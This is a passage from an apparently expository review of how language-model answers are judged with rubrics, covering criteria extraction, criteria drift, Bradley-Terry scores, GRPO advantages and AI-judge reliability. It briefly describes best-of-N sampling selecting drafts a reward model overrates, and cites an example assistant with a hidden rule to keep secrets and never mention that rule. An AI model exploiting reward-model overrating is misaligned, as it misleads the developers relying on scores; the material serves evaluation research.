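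The improvement partly results from how the lists were rated, because GPT-5 scored them on how well they separated the preferred answer from the rejected one, as well as on how well they captured the prompt's intent. The harm from misleading lists matters more to a developer, since they can cause a judge to choose the wrong answer when it would have chosen correctly without a list.

### Extracting criteria from preferences

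Developers who already have preference pairs can try to work out the criteria behind them. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model a prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, and asks it to list criteria that explain the preference. Some are "hard rules" from the prompt, such as a length limit, and others are "principles", such as sound reasoning. The same model then judges the pair using the list, and the researchers discard the list if the verdict doesn't match the original preference. They use the remaining lists to train one model to write criteria for new prompts and another to apply them.

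The resulting 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 70.1% across a set of benchmarks, compared with 61.7% for the best existing reward model of similar size. In one case, the prompt asked for fewer than two paragraphs. Two other reward models chose a longer answer that broke the limit, while the new judge, which had the limit on its list, rejected it.

*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents Auto-Rubric, a method that needs only 70 preference pairs. A model proposes criteria for one pair, checks whether they lead a judge to the preferred answer, and revises them if they don't. The system then represents each criterion as a vector, a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and selects a small set with a high *coding rate*, which measures how much space the vectors span. Near-duplicates add little to the rate, so the system leaves them out. With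 the final criteria, Qwen3-8B scored 80.91% on RewardBench 2, compared with 78.20% for a reward model built on the same base and trained on 26 million pairs. However, the coding rate measures only how much the criteria differ from one another, not how important they are.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built a similar procedure into the training of a reward model in 2025. In its *self-principled critique tuning*, the model reads a prompt and several answers, writes its own principles for judging them, criticises each answer against those principles and gives scores. Training rewards the model when its scores agree with the recorded preference.

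All three methods therefore justify a set of criteria by showing that it leads a judge to the preferred answer. This is evidence about why annotators chose as they did, but it doesn't show that the criteria define a good answer, and the criteria will miss whatever the annotators missed. Suppose annotators preferred Answer A, the polished lease summary with the wrong notice period. A model comparing it with Answer B would probably list headings and fuller coverage as criteria. If it also listed "gives the notice period correctly" and the judge took that seriously, the judge would pick B. That contradicts the label, so the OpenRubrics filter, which is meant to remove noise, would discard the list, including the one criterion that catches the mistake.

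The error in Answer A could even become a criterion. *QUBRIC* (2026) includes a prompt that has a model compare a "better" response, from a stronger teacher model, with a "worse" one from the policy. The model lists whatever the better response does well and the worse one lacks as "Critical" items, and each item must contain the specific facts a grader needs. If the teacher had written Answer A, the list might include "states that the notice period is one month".

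Comparison is also a poor way to find what both answers lack. If neither summary says that the tenant must give notice in writing, comparing them won't reveal the omission. The evaluator might notice it by using Scriven's test, which is to imagine a summary that passes every item but still fails the tenant.

Some of the preferences don't come from people. For their science and medical data, Liu and colleagues had two existing reward models choose the best and worst answers. One of the two datasets that Xie and colleagues use contains scores from GPT-4. Criteria drawn from such preferences describe what another model scores highly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria may reflect biases in the underlying models and data.

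Kawabata and Sugawara's remedy for misleading lists has the same limit, because it counts a list as helpful if it helps predict the recorded choice. They generate 16 lists for each pair, keep the ones that push a judge furthest towards and furthest away from that choice, and train the judge to ignore the ones that push it away. This raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RM-Bench, a reward-model test, from 81.3% to 87.8%.

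Extraction still has an advantage over an ordinary reward model because people can read the result. A developer who finds "uses clear headings" on the list can delete it, which she can't do with a preference stored in a model's weights. Across many pairs, some annotators will also have noticed errors, so accuracy will probably appear somewhere on the list. An evaluator could use the list as a first draft if someone then separates the criteria from the indicators and looks for what is missing.

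### What experts, users and models notice

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) compared criteria from different sources in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*. They recruited five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay people who had received help from a dietitian or tutor. Each participant wrote criteria for three prompts in one field, then revised them after reading three AI answers to each prompt. Five language models did the same.

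The dietitians drew on professional norms. For a question about breakfast cereal, one wanted recommendations with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre. They also wanted the chatbot to ask follow-up questions, which none of the models proposed as a criterion for the nutrition prompts. Lay users cared more about layout, plain language and practical matters such as cost. The models' criteria largely restated the prompt. For a question about Crohn's disease, one model's criterion was "clear, actionable dietary advice", which is reasonable but gives a grader little guidance.

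Reading the answers widened the gap between experts and models in one respect. When an answer recommended diets that a dietitian considered harmful, she added a criterion excluding them. The models tended to turn what was already in the answers into requirements, and they added nothing about errors or omissions. Sometimes a model's criteria contradicted the expert's. One model required an explanation of the glycaemic index, while a dietitian wanted the term left out.

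This was a small study of models from 2024 or earlier with deliberately minimal instructions, so current models with better prompts may well do better. It also didn't test which criteria produced better verdicts. Still, it suggests that evaluators have good reason to consult several sources, since no lay user wrote a criterion about a diet's safety and no dietitian initially wrote one about whether the answer was understandable.

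### Criteria that change during grading

After reading the answers, the dietitians added an average of 4.2 criteria about whether an answer was understandable. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) had already found this kind of change and named it *criteria drift*. They gave nine industry practitioners a tool that suggested criteria for a prompt, which was meant to pick out named entities, such as companies, from 100 tweets. The practitioners could edit the criteria and were asked to grade outputs as good or bad.

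In a study by Shankar and colleagues, five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a type of bad output they hadn't expected. The same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two had required every entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they could find out what their criteria were only by grading. The researchers conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before judging outputs.

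This seems to conflict with what evaluators recommend. Mavrot and colleagues report widespread agreement that evaluators should set criteria before an evaluation starts, and King's reason was that this stops anyone from changing the standard once it is under way. But evaluators revise their criteria too. Scriven describes a checklist for judging teachers that went through more than 30 revisions in response to experience and suggestions. Shankar and colleagues make a similar comparison with teachers who update a marking scheme as they discover common mistakes.

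The reason for changing a criterion matters more than the timing. Adding a criterion after an unexpected error is like adding ease of setting to the list for watches, because the reason for adding it doesn't depend on which output prompted it. Relaxing "all" to "most" because the model often fails is harder to defend. The model's failure rate doesn't show that the original rule was too strict for the people who will use the results, though there may be other good arguments that it was.

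A developer can allow for both by working out the criteria on trial outputs, recording the reason for each change, and then fixing the list before the real evaluation. She should also regrade anything she graded under an earlier version, as Shankar and colleagues suggest. One of their participants twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, to be consistent with earlier grades.

*RubricBench* is evidence against the strongest version of the drift argument, because its annotators wrote useful criteria before seeing either answer. However, each list of criteria covered only one prompt, and the researchers spot-checked some lists against other answers. The benefit of revising criteria remains unmeasured, because neither Shankar's study nor Szymanski's tested whether revised criteria led to better verdicts than fixed ones.

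Even a carefully fixed list of criteria can go out of date, since a new model may make mistakes the old one never did. *Rubricon* (2026) points out that much of the research on model-written criteria hasn't tested them on answers from later, stronger models.

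## Standards: the difference between better and good enough

Besides a list of criteria, an evaluator needs standards, which specify how well an answer has to do on those criteria. "States the terms of the lease correctly" is a sensible criterion for a summary, but someone still has to decide whether one wrong date makes the summary unacceptable or only worse than a perfect one. Most reward models learn only from comparisons between answers, which can't establish such a standard.

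### Ranking and grading

Scriven treats ranking and grading as separate operations that need different evidence. Ranking orders evaluands by merit relative to the others in the set, so the top item in one set may have negligible merit and the bottom item in another may be superb. Grading sorts evaluands into categories such as "excellent", "acceptable" and "unacceptable". Anything in a higher grade must be better than anything in a lower one, the grades must cover every likely case, and each grade's name must have a meaning of its own that fits the things in it.

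Suppose the chatbot drafts two more summaries of the tenant's lease. One gets the notice period wrong, and the other gets both the notice period and the deposit wrong. The first ranks higher, but both are "poor" under a rubric that gives that grade to any summary containing an error a reader could act on. If the chatbot then writes an accurate third draft, the first drops to second place, but its grade stays the same.

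Scriven concludes of grading and ranking that "neither can do the job of the other". A prize committee needs a ranking to find the best entry, while someone deciding whether any entry deserves a prize needs grades. Scriven slightly overstates the point, since grades give a rough order, and a ranking that includes one item of known quality tells us something about the quality of the items above and below it. But grades can't separate two things in the same grade, and a ranking with no item of known quality can't show whether anything in it is acceptable.

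He also describes a variant called gap-ranking, which adds the distances between places. In a horse race, for example, the winner might finish three lengths ahead of the second horse, and the second a head in front of the third. A standard reward model learns something similar.

### The missing zero in the Bradley-Terry model

Written out, the Bradley-Terry probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is:

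P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two answers, and σ converts any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a large positive gap gives nearly 100%.

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. If both scores go up by 10, the chance is still 73%, because it depends only on the gap between them. Any constant c added to both scores cancels out: (r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B). Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices probable, and c doesn't affect those probabilities, so even unlimited comparisons can't determine c. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) accordingly shows that a neural network can learn the true reward only up to an additive constant. The comparisons therefore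 can't establish the score at which an answer becomes acceptable.

The constant can also differ from one prompt to the next, because developers usually compare answers to the same prompt. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, therefore calls the zero level arbitrary for each prompt. A poor lease summary may score 2 while a good recipe scores −1. Scriven ridicules university handbooks that reserve an A for marks of 85% or more on every course, since 86% might be a middling B on an easy test and an A on a hard one. A developer who discards every answer below some fixed reward score makes a similar mistake. Comparing answers to different prompts, which Sun and colleagues favour for other reasons, would put the prompts on a common scale, but the whole scale could still shift up or down.

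Sun and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that each answer has a fixed value and that each annotator misjudges it by a random amount. The gap therefore reflects how consistently annotators would choose A, which isn't the same as how much better A is. If two summaries are excellent but one has a small flaw that everybody notices, the gap will be large.

A fixed cut-off may still work to some extent, because a reward model that has learned to recognise gibberish will probably give it a low score on any prompt. *ZeroPoint* (Marín, 2026) analyses the same weakness in models that pick from a list of options, such as the right queue for a support ticket. Four bad options can produce the same pattern of scores as four good ones, apart from a constant. Marín argues that a cut-off on such scores works only when training happens to produce consistent levels, which the training objective does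 not require.

### Letting annotators reject both answers

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, propose to collect the missing information by letting annotators reject both A and B instead of choosing one. The reject option gets a score, just as each answer does. They use a formula from the economist Daniel McFadden's work on choice, in which each option's share of the choices is proportional to e raised to the power of its score. In the table, A scores 2 and B scores 1, as before, and only the reject option's score changes.

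| Score of the reject option | Choose A | Choose B | Reject both | A's share among those who choose an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 73% |
| 3 | 24.5% | 9.0% | 66.5% | 73% |

Ordinary comparison data would show 73% for A in both cases, but most annotators in the first case are content with A, while two-thirds in the second want neither answer.

Adding a constant to all three scores would still change nothing, so Rho and Lee subtract the reject option's score from all three, which sets the reject option to 0. A then scores 2 in the first case and −1 in the second. A positive score means an annotator is more likely to take the answer than to reject everything, and a negative score means the opposite. The quality needed to score 0 can vary by prompt, and Rho and Lee expect people to be stricter about a factual question than about creative writing.

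Rho and Lee tested the idea on simulated annotators. A small language model, trained to write positive film reviews, received negative reviews as prompts and wrote two texts for each. An existing sentiment classifier scored every text from −1 to 1, and scores above 0 counted as acceptable. The simulation added random noise to the scores of both texts and the reject option, and recorded the highest as the annotator's choice. They trained a reward model on 10,000 of these choices and used it for best-of-N sampling.

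As the number of drafts per prompt (N) rose from 1 to 32, the selected texts got better on average, but the number of unacceptable texts that the reward model passed as acceptable also rose, from 104 to 210. On a hard prompt, where nearly every draft is bad, extra drafts mostly create more chances for the reward model to overrate one. Best-of-N sampling then selects the draft that the reward model overrates most.

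To fix this, Rho and Lee raise the pass mark as the number of drafts grows. They set it using prompts on which the model almost always fails, so that the best of 32 bad drafts is no more likely to pass than a single bad draft is at a pass mark of 0. The system writes 16 drafts and stops if the best one passes. Otherwise it writes 16 more and applies a higher mark.

This cut false acceptances from 210 to 63 and raised the share of passed texts that were acceptable from 88.0% to 94.3%. But the share of acceptable texts that passed fell from 95.4% to 65.7%. The system failed 548 acceptable texts instead of 74, so for each additional bad text it caught, it rejected about three more good ones. That trade-off could be reasonable for a lease summary but silly for a film review. With the pass mark left at 0, the same procedure ran 22% faster than drawing all 32 drafts, because it could stop at the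 first acceptable batch, but it made slightly more false acceptances.

The experiment confirms the statistics but can't show whether real annotators would apply a steady standard, because the simulated ones had one built in. The reject option also records only the *annotators'* standard. If they miss the incorrect notice period in Answer A, they will accept the answer however many options they have. Still, the data are easy to collect, and developers have thrown them away before. Rho and Lee point out that annotators for an earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, could mark both answers as invalid, and that its makers used the label only to remove those pairs.

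Marín's experiments suggest that such examples of failure matter more than the formula. ZeroPoint fixes the "no option fits" answer at zero, much as Rho and Lee fix the reject option. Marín also removed the correct option from 30% of the training lists, and most of the benefit came from those lists. A model that learned a separate rejection score from the same data made correct decisions just as often.

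Giving a model the option to reject everything is also not enough. Marín asked six commercial language models to sort requests and support tickets, with "None of these" as an extra option. In half of the 900 cases, none of the other options was right. The three OpenAI models chose a wrong option with at least 90% stated confidence in 23% to 26% of those cases, while the three Anthropic models did so in less than 2%.

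### Scores that look like grades

An AI judge that marks each answer out of ten seems to avoid the problem, because it doesn't compare answers. Researchers call this *pointwise* scoring, as opposed to pairwise. *CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a pointwise reward model that writes out its assessment before giving a score. The model reads the prompt and lists criteria before seeing any answer. It then marks each answer against that list, from 0 to 10 in half-point steps, so the same criteria apply to every answer to a prompt. Pointwise scoring also takes less computation when there are many answers, since the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of answers.

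The method works well by the usual measures. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 77.4% across five reward-model benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the next-best pointwise model with results on all five. Hu and colleagues also used it to train Qwen3-8B, a small language model, whose score on Arena-Hard, a chatbot test, rose from 66.5 to 77.6. Training with a reward model eight times larger instead raised the score to 74.7.

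None of this shows that a 7 out of 10 is good, because Hu and colleagues trained the model on pairwise preferences. In the main stage of training, an assessment is rewarded according to how often it scores the preferred answer above the rejected one. Scores of 9 and 8 therefore receive the same reward as scores of 3 and 2. The model learns the numbers in a preliminary stage, by imitating a larger model, Qwen3-Max. Hu and colleagues chose the examples so that the scores would spread as evenly as possible over the range. They did not check a 7 against a person's view of what deserves a 7 in either stage, but they suggest adding a small number of reliable human scores as anchors.

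Scriven requires the name of a grade to have a meaning of its own, which is missing here. A developer could meet this requirement by writing an evaluator's rubric for the scale and then checking whether the judge's scores follow it. One rule in the rubric might be that no lease summary with a wrong date can score above 3.

### Grading on the curve

Some training methods discard the standard even when the scores have one. In *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, the policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, typically between 4 and 16. Each answer then gets an "advantage":

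advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the policy more likely to write such an answer again, and a negative one makes it less likely. *GRRM* (2026), a paper on machine translation, observes that the method responds to an answer's quality relative to its group, not to its absolute score. The table shows some groups of four answers scored out of 5.

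| Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 2 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| 4, 4, 4, 5 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| 5, 5, 5, 4 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the first group, the average is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the last answer's advantage is 0.75 / 0.43, or +1.73. Training reinforces the 2 in that group as strongly as the 5 in the second group, and strongly discourages the 4 in the third. When all the scores in a group are equal, they have no effect, whether the answers are all terrible or all perfect. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) adds that the policy may still change a little then, because of the separate penalty for drifting from its starting point.

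Teachers who grade on the curve do much the same when they decide in advance what share of a class will get each grade. Scriven calls the practice "logically self-contradictory and ethically abhorrent". "Fail" means that the work wasn't acceptable, but teachers who grade this way fail whoever comes last, including students whose work was fine. He sees grading on the curve as a way to avoid judging quality, and says it could be valid only if classes never varied, every test were equally hard and nobody could cheat. He also thinks it is futile to try to avoid judging quality, because whoever decided how many marks each question is worth has already done so.

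Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint about GRPO in *CoRPO*. In one batch from early in training, 18% of the answers failed but still received a positive advantage because the rest of their group was worse. They instead compare each score with the group average or a fixed pass mark, whichever is higher. If the pass mark is 3, answers scoring 1, 1, 1 and 2 all receive a negative advantage, and the 2 is penalized least. Once a group's average exceeds the pass mark, the method works like ordinary GRPO, so good answers are still compared with one another.

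To test this, they trained Qwen3-8B to judge which of two solutions to a coding or maths problem was correct. The percentages are average accuracy over 16 attempts.

| Training and test | GRPO | With a pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on coding, tested on coding | 67.1 | 65.5 |
| Trained on coding, tested on maths | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| Trained on maths, tested on maths | 63.0 | 61.5 |
| Trained on maths, tested on coding | 47.0 | 47.2 |

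Garg and colleagues conclude that the pass mark helps a model learn skills that transfer to other subjects, but the differences are small, and one of the two gains in transfer is only 0.2 points. They also limit their proposal to tasks where correctness is objective, which leaves out most of what people ask chatbots to do.

### Which decisions need a standard

These modest results fit the best defence of GRPO, which is that training needs only a direction of improvement. A school grade is a lasting statement about a student, whereas an advantage is a small push to a policy and doesn't claim that an answer is good. Scriven's charge of self-contradiction therefore misses it. If all four drafts are bad, moving towards the least bad one is a sensible way to improve, and as the drafts get better, an answer has to be better to come out ahead. Sun and colleagues make a general version of this argument.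 They say that a reward model used for optimisation only has to put answers in the right order. (GRPO also uses the relative sizes of the gaps, so order isn't quite enough there.)

A ranking is also enough when someone has to choose one of the available options and would gain nothing by rejecting them all. A developer who has established that two models are safe and competent can release the one that wins more comparisons.

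Release decisions usually come before anyone has established that. A new model can beat the old one in 60% of comparisons and still misstate notice periods, because the old one may have misstated them more often. When OpenAI promised, after the GPT-4o update, that some problems could block a launch however good the user metrics were, it was promising to apply a standard as well as a ranking. (Evaluators call a minimum of this kind a bar.)

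A chatbot also needs a standard to decide when to abstain. If it writes 16 summaries of the lease and all of them get the notice period wrong, the reward model can still pick the best one, but the tenant would be better off if the chatbot told him to read the clause himself or passed the question to a person. A developer who filters training data needs a standard too, because keeping the top tenth of a bad batch means training on bad answers.

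### Evidence that comparisons are more reliable

One practical reason for developers to prefer comparisons is that judges may be better at them. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) provides detailed evidence for this in AI judges. In its main dataset of about 350,000 judgements, nine AI judges scored the answers of 42 systems from 0 to 5. The systems were 14 models, each with three prompt set-ups. The questions came from three well-known chatbot tests and a fourth set that Anand had selected for telling systems apart.

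Anand measures reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the differences in scores reflect only real differences between systems, and 0.8 is the conventional minimum. Asking more questions helps, because it averages out the luck of which questions came up. It can't correct a judge that likes one system's style, since the judge will like it on every question. A single judge's reliability therefore has a ceiling:

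ceiling = S / (S + D)

S is the variance between systems, and D is the variance from judges disagreeing about particular systems. On MT-Bench questions, the ceiling for a single judge was 0.600, so one judge couldn't reach the conventional minimum even with unlimited questions.

In the pairwise test, four judges compared 12 systems with a fixed opponent, GPT-4o-mini, on 24 questions, seeing each pair in both orders. The judges hardly disagreed about which systems were better, and the ceiling rose to 0.986 (interval 0.934 to 1.000). Some of the systems were old and weak, which made the comparisons easier, but the ceiling was still between 0.954 and 0.974 without the models from 2023.

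Part of the difference comes from the choice of judges, because the panel of nine included an outdated model and a deliberately weak one. With only the six current models, the pointwise ceiling rose to 0.798 on MT-Bench questions and was between 0.829 and 0.929 on the other three sets. Without the 2023 models, the interval for the pairwise test goes down to 0.824, so the advantage of comparisons is much less certain for good judges on well-chosen questions.

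The pointwise judges also had a hard task, because Anand gave them a generic scale for overall quality. When the judges used MT-Bench's instructions, with a 1-to-10 scale and reference answers for some questions, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798 on matched material. An evaluator would expect something like this, since a judge without a standard has to invent one. Anand didn't test a rubric that describes each level of performance.

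Comparisons are also sensitive to the order of the answers. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, more than the median improvement of 7.0 points in 53 published comparisons that Anand collected. Showing each pair in both orders deals with this bias, but only about 16% of papers in a related audit controlled for order.

Reliability in this sense also mostly measures agreement between judges. Four judges who all preferred polished writing would count as very reliable about Answer A. Every system was compared with GPT-4o-mini, so a 70% win rate means only that a system usually beat GPT-4o-mini. To show that the system is good enough, somebody would also have to grade GPT-4o-mini's answers.

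That suggests a way to get a standard out of comparisons. A lawyer could pick a summary of the tenant's lease that is only just acceptable, and the AI judge could decide whether each new draft is better than that one. The lawyer would set the standard, and the judge would only have to compare drafts, which is easier. But each new lease would need its own borderline summary, so the method suits a landlord who uses one standard contract better than a chatbot that reads whatever its users paste in.

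## Checking an answer against each criterion

Once a developer has criteria and standards, a judge still has to read each answer and decide how well it meets them. For Answer A, the polished lease summary with the wrong notice period, the judge decides whether it gives the notice period correctly, whether it mentions the deposit, and so on for each criterion. Developers usually give this work to an AI judge because it involves so many decisions. HealthBench requires 48,562 of them for every model it tests.

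### What the judge receives and returns

The judge needs the user's prompt, the answer, the wording of the criterion and any evidence the criterion refers to, such as the lease.

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source toolkit that allows three kinds of verdict. A yes-or-no criterion is met or unmet. An ordinal criterion has ordered levels, such as 1 to 5 for clarity, and a nominal one has categories without an order, such as a formal or a friendly tone. The toolkit deliberately leaves out free-form numerical scores and instead assigns each category a fixed value between 0 and 1.

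The judge can also answer "cannot assess", which is the right verdict on the notice period if nobody supplied the lease. The developer then has to decide how to score that verdict. They could drop the criterion from the total, but then a summary could get full marks even though nobody checked its notice period.

Evaluators also ask for evidence that bears on the criterion itself, so good headings should not affect a verdict about the notice period. For graded verdicts, they ask for a description of each level, as in King's tables, so that two graders who both write "3" mean the same thing. Rao and Callison-Burch require the judge to give a reason that cites evidence, though they warn that such reasons are rationalisations after the fact. A quoted sentence is still useful because a person can compare it with the lease.

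### How often the verdicts are right

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of yes-or-no verdicts in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* They collected 2,458 checks, each pairing one human-written criterion with either a long research report or the transcript of a coding agent, an AI system that edits code and runs tools over many steps. Two groups of people independently labelled every check. They agreed on 90.4% and then settled the rest.

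Peng and colleagues scored 18 AI judges by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met criteria that a judge passes and the share of unmet criteria that it fails. A judge that passes everything gets 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on research reports, with 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored highest on coding transcripts, with 89.4%. The human labellers averaged 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels, so the best judges were about as accurate as trained people. But the conditions were favourable, because the researchers had removed criteria that were ambiguous, subjective or impossible to verify from the material.

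AI judges do worse when a criterion is subjective. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares five judges with three people on the same set of answers. On a criterion that could be checked, the judges agreed with the people 88% as much as the people agreed with each other. On two subjective criteria, the figures were 58% and 66%.

AI judges can also be less accurate on graded criteria than on yes-or-no ones. When Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, it matched the reference label for factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion, 87% of the time. On four graded criteria, such as helpfulness, it matched the exact level only 38% to 58% of the time, but was within one level 85% to 93% of the time.

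Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) also ran a larger comparison, on 5,003 pairs of answers and criteria, in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. On all seven sets of graded criteria, three inexpensive AI judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On six of the seven, all three gave lower grades on average than people did. The human raters had worked from each benchmark's own instructions, while the judges read the researchers' versions of the rubrics, so the judges may have missed conventions their rubrics didn't state. An evaluator would want to fix the rubrics' descriptions of each grade level before blaming the judges.

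### Requirements overlooked and added

Peng and colleagues read through the mistakes of the strongest judges and found two main kinds. In *partial satisfaction*, the judge passes an answer that meets only part of the criterion. In *requirement expansion*, it fails an answer for lacking something the criterion doesn't require, such as a particular wording.

In one of their examples, a coding assistant has two hidden instructions: never reveal secret keys, and never mention this rule. When a user asks for a key, the assistant refuses and explains that the workspace has a strict rule against exposing secrets. The criterion forbids quoting or paraphrasing the hidden instructions, so the answer doesn't meet it, but the judge passes the answer because the assistant kept the key secret. A judge could make the same mistake with the criterion "says when and how to give notice" by passing a lease summary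 that gives only a date. It could also make the error of requirement expansion by failing an accurate summary for not citing the clause number, which the criterion doesn't require.

Whether a judge was too strict or too lenient depended on the model and the task. On coding transcripts, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as required, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was one of the permissive judges. Telling a judge to be strict raised one weaker model's score on coding by 11.8 points but lowered a stronger model's by 9.2.

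The three judges' errors overlapped by only 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding, which suggests that a panel of different models would catch many of them. Rao and Callison-Burch's larger comparison, which also tested Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities instead of text, is less encouraging. The AI judges repeated 96% of the wrong answers Jev was most confident about, compared with about 50% if their mistakes had been independent. Most of the material in that comparison used graded criteria, where judges may share a misreading of the scale, so panels are probably more useful for clear yes-or-no checks.

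Asking one judge the same question several times helps less. Peng and colleagues found that nearly all the benefit of majority voting came within three to five votes, because more votes can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time. GPT-5 mini, the judge in *Rubricon*, gave matching verdicts on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs, so voting could have changed few verdicts.

### Levels and their numbers

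If the descriptions of the levels determine a graded verdict, the numbers attached to them shouldn't matter. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested this by reversing the scale, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent", while keeping the criteria the same. They then converted each reversed score back, by subtracting it from 6 on a five-point scale, and counted how often it matched the original.

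Judges' scores also vary when nothing changes, so the researchers ran the original version twice to measure that variation. On one set of news summaries, Gemma-4-31B gave the same score 97.7% of the time on the repeat run but only 80.8% of the time after the reversal, a drop of 16.9 points. GPT-5.4 matched its original score about as often after the reversal, at 81.9%, but it matched only 86.2% of the time on the repeat run, so the reversal lowered its agreement by only about 4 points.

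Agreement fell in 34 of the 35 pairings of seven judges with five benchmarks, and by more than 2 points in 30 of them. The largest drop was 33 points, for Gemma on a ten-point scale. GPT-4o-mini lost 24 points even on a benchmark that describes every level.

A scale on which 1 is best is unusual, and people would probably make mistakes with it too. The test shows that the numbers influence the verdict independently of the descriptions, but not that scores on an ordinary scale are wrong. The effect was usually smallest when judges could check a summary against its source, and larger for qualities such as coherence, although Kim and colleagues found exceptions and offer this only as a hypothesis. Averaging scores from the two scale directions usually improved agreement with human ratings, but not consistently more than averaging two ordinary runs did.

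Developers are more likely to choose between ordinary scales, and that choice can matter too. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models rate the sentiment and toxicity of about 500 sentences each. They varied the amount of detail in the prompt and used four scales: 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1, and 0 to 100. After conversion to the 1-to-7 scale, the average rating under each set-up typically differed from the human average by only 0.11 points. But changing the scale alone could move a judge's average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points.

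Most of that came from the −3 to 3 scale, where judges rated sentences as more toxic than people did. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suspect that the judges treated 0 as "neutral" when it was only the midpoint between the least and most toxic. Longer prompts that described the levels and gave examples reduced the problem, as an evaluator would expect.

An earlier study, *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024), seems to contradict this, but its measure, correlation with human ratings, can miss much of what level descriptions are for. The study compared judges given only a criterion's name with judges given a full definition and a description of every score. The added detail barely changed GPT-4 Turbo's correlation (0.468 to 0.469), though the small Llama 3 8B improved from 0.294 to 0.352. Correlation measures whether a judge's scores rise and fall with people's scores,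 so it would stay the same if a judge marked everything two points too low.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, shows that AI judges can correlate similarly with human marks and still differ widely in severity. Twelve judges gave 977 Portuguese-language essays marks out of 1,000, and their correlations with human marks all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Yet the harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on average. Switching to a new version of the same model could shift marks by up to 133 points. Sunkavalli found that adjusting each judge against 30 to 100 essays already marked by people removed most of the correctable error. In the worst case, this cut the share of false fails at a pass mark from 56% to 10%.

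### Mistakes in the costly direction

Changing a prompt can also alter which mistakes a judge makes without changing how many it makes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave the same ten models 600 difficult questions with the correct answers, and asked them to mark another model's answer to each question as right or wrong. Average accuracy was 96.5%, which is somewhat inflated because they treated the judges' majority verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the set-ups agreed.

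With a minimal prompt, 81.3% of the judges' errors were wrong answers that they passed. With a long, detailed prompt, the share was 52.4%, and overall accuracy hardly changed. A judge with 96.5% accuracy makes about 21 errors in 600 judgments, so with the longer prompt it would pass roughly 11 wrong answers instead of 17, and fail more correct ones. Switching models changed the share of errors that were false passes by up to 56.1 percentage points. For a tenant, a false pass on the notice period could cost a month's rent, while a false fail might only make the chatbot write another draft. A developer choosing a judge would therefore need to know which kind of error it tends to make, as well as its accuracy.

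### Verdicts predicted without the answer

A verdict should depend on the answer, but Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, could often predict it from the criterion alone. They had Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, judge four other models' answers to HealthBench conversations. They trained a classifier to predict the verdicts from the text of each criterion, without the conversation or the answer. Its balanced accuracy on new criteria was between 80% and 88%, depending on which model had written the answers.

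An innocent explanation is that some criteria are harder to meet than others. A teacher could similarly predict which exam questions most of a class will get wrong without reading any answers. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge this, so they also tested whether verdicts changed when they should have.

The researchers had another small model write two answers to the same conversation, one meant to meet a criterion and one meant to break it. In 493 such pairs, the judge passed the good answer and failed the bad one only 37.7% of the time. It did the reverse in 17.8% of pairs and gave both answers the same verdict in the rest. In a second test, they kept the answer and reversed the criterion. The verdict changed as expected for 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's.

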